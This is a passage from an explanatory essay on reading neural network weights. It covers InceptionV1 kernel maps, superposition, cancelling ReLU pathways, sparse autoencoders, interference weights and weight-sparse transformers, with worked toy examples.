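| Andrade and colleagues, median at the best point | 13.3% | 188% |

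The first row is based on the assumption that Andrade and Konkle measure sparsity as Hamblin and colleagues do, by the share of connections that remain. The gap between 45.3 and 5.0 per cent suggests that the size of a circuit depends heavily on the procedure and on how much loss the researchers accept.

The last row matters most for weight diagrams. Removing most of the connections often made the category's neuron better at its task, so the deleted weights had been affecting its output. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. A circuit that scores 188 per cent may capture what identifies a category, but it doesn't reproduce the original neuron, which makes mistakes that the circuit avoids. The same caution applies to the hand-written curve circuit, because a simplified version can do the task well without fully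 describing how the network does it.

### Whether large weights are the ones that matter

Weight size did worse than the gradient-based scores in Hamblin and colleagues' tests partly because a large weight can feed a neuron that has little effect on the chosen one. If a connection with a weight of 2 reaches the chosen neuron only through another with a weight of 0.01, its effect is 0.02 per unit of activation. Two moderate weights in a row, 0.5 and 0.3, have a larger effect, 0.15.

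For a neuron's direct inputs, the relationship is closer. The contribution of one input at one position is the sum of its kernel's weights times the activations in the window, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

| Σ W × in | ≤ norm of W × norm of the activations in the window

A kernel with a norm of 0.5 can contribute at most 2 when the activations have a norm of 4. This partly justifies ranking kernel maps by norm, because a weak kernel can't matter much unless its input is very active. But a strong kernel may contribute nothing. If its weights are 0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right, an input that fires equally on both sides has no effect. The largest weights are good candidates for the important connections, but finding out which ones are important requires measuring their effect on real images.

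*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studies learned features, each a direction in a layer's activations, instead of single neurons. It describes two ways to connect a feature in one layer to a feature in the next. The first is to multiply the weights by the two directions, which extends the kernel map to combinations of neurons. A strong connection found this way shows the effect the earlier feature could have on the later one. The second is to remove the earlier feature's activity and find the later feature that changes most, which shows the effect the earlier feature had on the images tested.

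In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Žukowska and colleagues (2026) test connections in vision transformers, which use a mechanism called attention instead of convolutions to exchange information between patches of an image. Their test doesn't use the size of the weights. They erase the object from a photograph and fill in the gap to make a corrupted version. Then they run the network with activations from the original photograph along the connections in a proposed circuit, and activations from the corrupted one along all the others. If the network still recognizes the object, the circuit carries the information needed to recognize it.

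Measured effects also have a weakness, because they depend on the choice of images. Žukowska and colleagues point to recent work on the brittleness of circuits, which uses randomized smoothing to guarantee that limited changes to the image collection won't change which neurons belong to a circuit. A kernel's norm doesn't depend on images, so it remains a reasonable way to choose which connections to draw first, provided someone then tests the drawing on images.

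## What the displays left out

Testing a display on images can expose a misreading, but only of what the display shows, and the displays left out much of InceptionV1's computation. One reason is that each kernel map shows the weights between two individual neurons, but the network doesn't always represent a feature with a single neuron.

### One weight with many meanings

Mixed4e 55 responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. Its feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues concluded that these triggers are unrelated rather than linked by some subtle shared property.

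Mixed4e 55 fires for both cat faces and cars, and its weight to a later neuron has the same effect in either case. Suppose the later neuron detects cats and the weight is 0.5. A cat face that raises mixed4e 55 to 2 adds 1 to the later neuron's total, and so does a car that raises it to 2. Other inputs then have to inhibit the cat detector enough to keep it from firing at cars. The kernel map shows only the 0.5, so it doesn't reveal that the connection helps the later neuron detect cats but also pushes it toward firing at cars.

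The ambiguity multiplies when the later neuron also has several meanings. If two neurons have five meanings each, there are 25 connections between their meanings. Perhaps five are useful and twenty are side effects, but all 25 share one weight, so editing one changes the rest. This is true of every cell in a 5 by 5 kernel map.

Olah and colleagues saw two possible solutions to polysemantic neurons. Researchers could "unfold" a trained network, turning these neurons into pure features, or train networks that don't develop them. Others have since tried both approaches.

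### How a car detector ends up in dog neurons

The car detector in mixed4c shows how neurons can come to respond to more than one kind of object. The next layer, mixed4d, spreads the car signal across neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of keeping it in a dedicated car neuron.

Layer mixed4c had already separated cars from dogs before they were mixed together, so Olah and colleagues argue that the mixing is in some sense deliberate rather than a failure to tell them apart. They suggest that superposition saves neurons for more important tasks. A space with n dimensions can hold only n perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. A layer can therefore give each feature its own direction with a little overlap, and later layers can still distinguish the features as long as overlapping ones rarely occur together.

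A toy version needs only two neurons. Neuron A fires for poodles, neuron B fires for huskies, and both fire for cars. In the next layer, a car detector computes ReLU(A + B − 1) and a poodle detector computes ReLU(A − B):

| Photograph | A | B | Car detector | Poodle detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Husky | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Poodle and husky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

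Two neurons thus store three features, and the detectors identify each one correctly when it appears alone. They fail on the last photograph because a poodle beside a husky produces the same activations as a car. This causes few errors if such photographs are rare.

Even when drawn correctly, the weights would mislead a reader who knows A and B only as dog neurons. B also responds to cars, but to this reader its positive weight to the car detector would look like a mistake, since huskies aren't evidence of cars. The negative weight from B to the poodle detector would look like a contrast between two breeds, but it also keeps cars from activating the poodle detector.

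The real circuit is a single example, so it shows that superposition can happen in InceptionV1 but not how much of the network works this way. The argument also depends on the mixed4c neuron responding only to the feature it is labeled with.

### Opposite cases that cancel

A drawing can also lose a strong connection between neurons that each have one clear meaning. The neuron mixed3b 345 detects vertical boundaries between objects. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, its evidence includes edges, colour contrasts, the ends of lines, and changes between fine and coarse texture. The fine texture can be on either side of an object's outline, so mixed3b 345 has positive weights from high-low frequency detectors of both polarities. These weights form a vertical line down the middle of the map.

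Conv2d2 89 is one of the neurons that strongly influence those detectors. In *Visualizing Weights*, its connections to them are clearly visible, but its influence has washed out in the multiplied-out connection to mixed3b 345.

The arithmetic is simple. Let h_left and h_right be the amounts of fine texture on the two sides. One detector responds to fine texture on the left and the other to fine texture on the right, and the boundary neuron adds them:

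boundary = ReLU(h_left − h_right) + ReLU(h_right − h_left) = |h_left − h_right|

The boundary neuron fires whenever the two sides differ. Without the ReLUs, the sum is:

(h_left − h_right) + (h_right − h_left) = 0

The multiplied-out map is therefore blank, even though fine texture on the left excites the boundary neuron when the right side is coarse and inhibits it when the right side is even finer. The map would still be blank if all the weights were ten times larger.

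As with bottlenecks, ignoring the ReLU causes the cancellation, but here it follows directly from the neuron's function. Any neuron that responds the same way to two opposite patterns tends to produce it. For example, the conv2d1 neurons that combine an edge detector with its negative would look blank if their weights were multiplied back to the pixels.

The problem affects boundary detection, the main use of the high-low frequency detectors. When *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the norm of their weights from this family, eight of the top 20 helped detect boundaries. Inhibition can disappear in the same way. Some high-low frequency detectors inhibit mixed3b 314, a double boundary detector, where an object should continue without a break, and these weights are also much the same for both polarities.

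*Visualizing Weights* suggests three remedies, all of which use gradients that take the ReLUs into account. The first is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce between the two neurons, which is 1 in the example above, so the connection becomes visible. The second is to calculate the gradient for a particular image. For h_left, this gives +1 when the first detector fires and −1 when the second does. The third is to collect gradients from many images and factorize them into a few typical cases. But these methods depend on images or activations, so the result no longer shows the weights alone. A simpler precaution is to draw the two layers of connections separately before multiplying them.

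### The long tail of small weights

Superposition is another reason weak connections may matter. *Visualizing Weights* suggests that, because of polysemantic neurons, "a very important and subtle story" could be hiding in the many small weights.

Suppose a layer spreads a feature evenly over 100 neurons, each with an activation of 0.1 when the feature is present. If each connects to a later neuron with a weight of 0.1, it adds only 0.01 to that neuron's input, but together the 100 add 1. Another input neuron represents a different feature by itself, with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5, so it adds 0.5. A figure of the five strongest connections would include this neuron but at most four of the 100, which together have twice its effect.

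If the signs were random, the 100 contributions would mostly cancel, even though the individual weights would be just as small. Whether the weights matter depends on how well their pattern matches the pattern of activations, which a ranking of single kernels can't show.

### Looking for directions instead of neurons

To recognize such a pattern, a researcher must know which combination of neurons represents the feature. In 2020, the year the first Circuits articles appeared, Dey, Taylor and colleagues made an early attempt to find these combinations in InceptionV1. They warned in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* that studying the preferred stimulus of single neurons is insufficient and sometimes misleading. They recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each of a million photographs, reduced them to a few directions, and made synthetic images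 for points along each direction.

Dey and colleagues first tried this on 28 artificial edge filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase (which side of the edge is dark). Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions that vary independently, recovered all three properties. PCA missed the angle, and NMF found none of the three. They suggest that NMF may have failed because its values can't be negative. This result doesn't count against using NMF on weights, where the aim is to name groups of input neurons.

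On conv2d0 and conv2d1, ICA with 16 components found all seven properties that the researchers expected from the Circuits descriptions, including the frequency of edges and the contrast between green and purple. They acknowledge that interpreting the images is subjective and that people more readily notice what they expect. The method also can't reverse superposition, because separating features that share neurons requires finding more directions than there are neurons, and 16 components are far fewer than the 64 neurons in each layer.

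### Sparse autoencoders on early vision

A sparse autoencoder can do this. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations at one position as a sum of features from a dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) × d_i

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is present. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f_i, so only a few features are active at a time.

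Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the five layers of early vision. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, chosen so that positions with large activations appeared more often. To save computation, Gorton used only one branch of each mixed layer:

| Layer | Part used | Neurons | Features per neuron | Dictionary size |
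|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | whole layer | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | whole layer | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | whole layer | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a | 3x3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b | 5x5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 |

The curve detectors of mixed3b are the best-studied neurons in the network, and Olah and colleagues had described them as jointly covering every orientation. Gorton tested the learned features on drawn curves with a range of orientations and radii, as the Circuits researchers had done with the neurons. Some features closely matched known curve neurons, but others responded to intermediate orientations that activated no neuron in the family. A grid with one row per curve neuron has no row for these orientations. If a later neuron uses one of them, its weights for that curve are spread over neurons with other labels, where they are easy to dismiss as noise.

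The autoencoders also split several neurons whose weights are hard to read:

- **conv2d1 44.** The Circuits researchers couldn't categorize this neuron. It contributes to features for brightness gradients in various orientations, colour contrast, and complex edge patterns.
- **mixed3b 376.** This neuron responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side. It splits into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur, both with the same orientation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* had displayed it as one of four examples of object boundary detectors.
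- **mixed3b 359.** This "double curve" neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. It splits mainly into a detector for each curve and a third feature that still responds to both.

Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. This supports the suspicion but also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

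The paper describes itself as a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic count. It identifies features by the images that activate them, not by the weights between them. Gorton also found that the version of InceptionV1 in the Lucent library handled one normalization step differently from the original, which significantly changed the network's behaviour. Anyone comparing new features with the old diagrams needs the corrected version.

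### Features spread across branches

A later experiment on all of mixed3b found that features spread across branches, contrary to Gorton's initial assumption that each would stay within the branch whose window suited it best. The share of a feature's positive weights that belonged to neurons in the 5x5 branch ranged from almost nothing to about 80 per cent, with curve detectors among the most concentrated there. The features from the original experiment remain valid, but autoencoders trained on one branch miss features that depend on several.

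Features that span branches complicate weight diagrams, because neurons in different branches have kernel maps of different sizes. One could draw the connections into such a feature by centring each neuron's map in a 5 by 5 grid and adding the maps, weighted by each neuron's share of the feature. The result would be approximate, because each neuron applies its own ReLU before its output is combined with the others.

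*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* extended the method to mixed4a through mixed4e, training on whole layers. Its autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the 32 strongest features at each position. With 16 features per neuron, the dictionary for mixed4b's 512 neurons has 8,192 entries. Each autoencoder was trained on the ten positions with the largest activations in each photograph, about a billion positions in total.

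Features concentrated in the 5x5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c often detect animals in a particular pose, such as facing left, or in a particular part of the picture. Features in the 5x5 branches of mixed4d and mixed4e tend to be specific to a species or breed. Colour features in mixed4d rely heavily on the 1x1 branch. The paper bases these results on selected examples and doesn't attempt a full catalogue.

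The paper also traces a circuit through three layers. Two mixed4b features, for animals facing left and right, feed one mixed4c feature, which in turn feeds mixed4d features for white fluffy fur and dog legs. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit, where later neurons also combine left-facing and right-facing cases. About 40 per cent of the mixed4c feature's norm comes from the 5x5 branch, which has only an eighth of the layer's channels. The paper labels this feature inconsistently, describing it in one place as detecting animal faces and in another as detecting animals near the bottom of the image.

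The paper reports that Gorton has also found interpretable features in mixed5b and a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b, so the method now reaches the end of the network.

### Drawing weights between learned features

Once researchers have two sets of features, they can make a kernel map for any pair. The glossary of Olah and colleagues already gave the rule, which multiplies the weights by a direction at each end:

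K[dx, dy] = Σ d[i] × W[dx, dy, i, o] × e[o]

The sum runs over all input neurons i and output neurons o. The list d gives the earlier feature's activation pattern, and e gives how much each output neuron counts towards the later feature.

In the example with poodles and huskies, the directions are (1, 0) for poodles, (0, 1) for huskies and (1, 1) for cars. Multiplying them by the weights into the two detectors gives:

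| Feature | Weight to car detector | Weight to poodle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1 | 1 |
| Husky | 1 | −1 |
| Car | 2 | 0 |

The car now has its own row, which correctly shows that it excites the car detector and doesn't affect the poodle detector. But the weight of 1 from poodles to the car detector exists only because poodles and cars share neuron A, and it never improves the answer. The detector's bias cancels this weight when a poodle appears alone, and the weight contributes to falsely detecting a car when a poodle appears beside a husky. Separating the features therefore makes the map clearer but doesn't remove the side effects of superposition.

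### Large weights that do nothing useful

Researchers call such side effects interference weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) identified specific ones in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Transformers are the design behind most language models, and this one predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The researchers replaced its polysemantic neurons with 4,096 learned features and multiplied out the weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Each pair, which had previously shared a stream of 256 channels with the others, now had its own virtual weight, for a total of about 331 million. Multiplied-out maps in InceptionV1 expand the weights in a similar way, so some of them may contain interference too.

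In the direct path from input to output, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make the predictions worse. To find out how common such weights are, Turner, Wu and Batson measured two properties of each weight. Helpfulness is how much the model's average error rises when they remove the weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the predicted probabilities:

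effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a is the list of amounts the weight adds to each token's score, and the variance is weighted by the predicted probabilities p. Suppose one weight adds 3 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3. The first weight is three times larger, but its effectiveness is only about 0.00045. The second weight's effectiveness is 0.105, more than 200 times as much.

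Weights of every size included both helpful and harmful ones. For a feature that detects Chinese text, the largest weights were sensible and helpful. The weights for a feature that fires on line breaks were more misleading, because the largest positive ones came from the position in the text and a second path through the model almost exactly offset them. Conversely, Conv2d2 89 has a strong influence but a weak multiplied-out map.

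The full model's error was about 3.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information). Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised it by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the error far more. This supports the suspicion that size is a poor guide to which connections to draw, at least for virtual weights.

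Removing the interference did not leave the sparse, readable model the researchers had also hoped for. In a random sample, 47.6 per cent of the weights were helpful on average, which implies far more helpful weights than the model has parameters. Their usefulness was very uneven, and the researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.43 per cent account for 90 per cent of the total. That would still be about eight million weights for a tiny model, and Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that reducing the number further requires a better set of features.

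### Training networks with few weights

The other solution is to train sparse networks, which *Visualizing Weights* suggests might eliminate the small weights. The paper describes it as speculative whether findings about sparse networks would apply to ordinary ones.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could perform the task. When a sparse model and a dense model predicted text equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

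One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, which moves information between positions, uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person can inspect every one, whereas a single mixed3a neuron in InceptionV1 has 192 inputs.

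A circuit in a sparse model counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. It did, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that sparse and dense models can share an algorithm, which was in doubt in 2021.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and some concepts are still spread over several nodes. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect the model's actual computations.

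The evidence is less encouraging for vision. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from trained vision transformers and compared the pruned models' circuits for recognizing individual classes with those of the original model. The weights became more modular, but the circuits didn't shrink. To reach the same fidelity, four pruned models needed a share of their nodes that was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than the original's. Part of this difference may come from the test, because it replaces deleted nodes with their average activations, which pruned models tolerate less well. With a different replacement, one model with 70 per cent of its weights removed still had larger circuits, but another with 90 per cent removed showed no clear difference. Deleting small weights after training therefore seems a poor substitute for training with few weights from the start.

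### Explaining one weight at a time

The weights that remain in a sparse model may still lack a simple meaning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this for individual weights across ordinary text rather than on a chosen task. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A large language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "the current token is one of these numbers".

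To score a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. For a good rule, the first restoration had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and the second could recover at most 25 per cent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions and work reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Type | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
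|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Python code | sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, simple stories | sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, simple stories | dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, general text | dense | 0.4% |

Sparse training thus made individual weights much easier to explain, although most nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights had one. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does, so they provide less than the Circuits researchers wanted from a kernel map. A dense network's weights may still be readable despite the low figures for dense models, since a weight may make sense as part of an arc or a family without having a simple rule of its own, as in InceptionV1's curve detectors.

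### Splitting an existing network into sparse parts

Training a new sparse network doesn't explain an old dense one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead approximate each weight matrix of a trained language model as a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

Each unit between A and B connects a few inputs to a few outputs. This resembles factoring kernel maps into channel and spatial factors, but with sparsity in place of the non-negative constraint. It can also have far more factors than the two or three in a weight diagram, because it is meant to replace the original weights, not just summarize them.

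Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP (fully connected) weight matrices in the main layers of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. After they adjusted the remaining numbers, the error was 3.44 nats, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch with about as many nonzero weights. The method used 20.6 million tokens of text, under 1 per cent of the 2.88 billion needed for the sparse model.

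When the new units replaced a single matrix, circuits made from them needed fewer connections than circuits made from two learned alternatives, on models as large as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. An exact SVD, whose factors are dense, needed more connections to preserve the same behaviour, so the advantage came from the sparsity and not merely from splitting the matrix.

The researchers also fitted the factors to the weights alone, without any text. With 75 per cent of the entries removed, these factors matched the original matrix more closely than those fitted to real activations, with a relative error of 0.366 instead of 0.415, but they preserved the model's behaviour less well. Factors can therefore match the weights more closely and still preserve less of what the network does, which also applies to the factors in weight diagrams. Yan and colleagues found recognizable meanings for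 several units but caution against treating every unit as independent or as having a single meaning.

### The case for keeping neurons

Neurons may be a better choice than their reputation suggests, though these methods all look for something to replace them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They ranked the units by estimated importance, kept the top ones, and replaced the others' activations with their averages.

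About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and replacing only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no sparser.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because many studies measured an MLP's outputs instead of its neurons' activations. An MLP computes the activations first and then mixes them through another weight matrix, and using the mixed outputs required circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations work better because the non-linear step acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. InceptionV1's ReLU also acts on each neuron separately, and the Circuits researchers studied activations after this step, so they had used the more favourable measurement.

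RelP, a better way to estimate importance, closed the rest of the gap. It calculates gradients while holding each non-linear step in its state for the current input, whereas multiplied-out weights ignore these steps. For the boundary detector mixed3b 345, holding the ReLUs in their state for one photograph would keep only the polarity present, so conv2d2 89's contributions would no longer cancel out.

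Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the network. A dictionary only approximates the activations, and the error may contain some of the computation. But a small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because any of the 200 neurons that matter for one grammatical choice may do something unrelated in other sentences, just as mixed4e 55 responds to both cats and cars.
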